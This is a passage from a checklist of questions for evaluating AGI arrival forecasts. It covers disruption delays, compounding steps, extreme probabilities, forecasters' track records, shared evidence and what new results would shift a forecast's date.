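5. Does each disruption come with a length of delay as well as a probability? "A 20% chance of war" isn't enough to adjust a forecast.
6. Would the disruption begin before AGI was due, and would it then push AGI past the deadline?
7. If the forecaster multiplies several steps, would failure at one step really prevent AGI by the deadline, or could success elsewhere make up for it?
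8. If the answer is below 5% or above 95%, has the forecaster allowed for routes and obstacles that nobody has thought of?
9. Has anyone scored the forecaster's earlier numbers? Todd correctly predicted in 2025 that all four of the methods then driving progress would keep working, but the figures he derived from this were still too low. Being right about causes doesn't guarantee accurate dates.
10. Does the forecast rest on different evidence from the others, or do they all depend on the same model or the same METR report?
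11. What result in the next year or two would make the forecaster change the date, and by how much?
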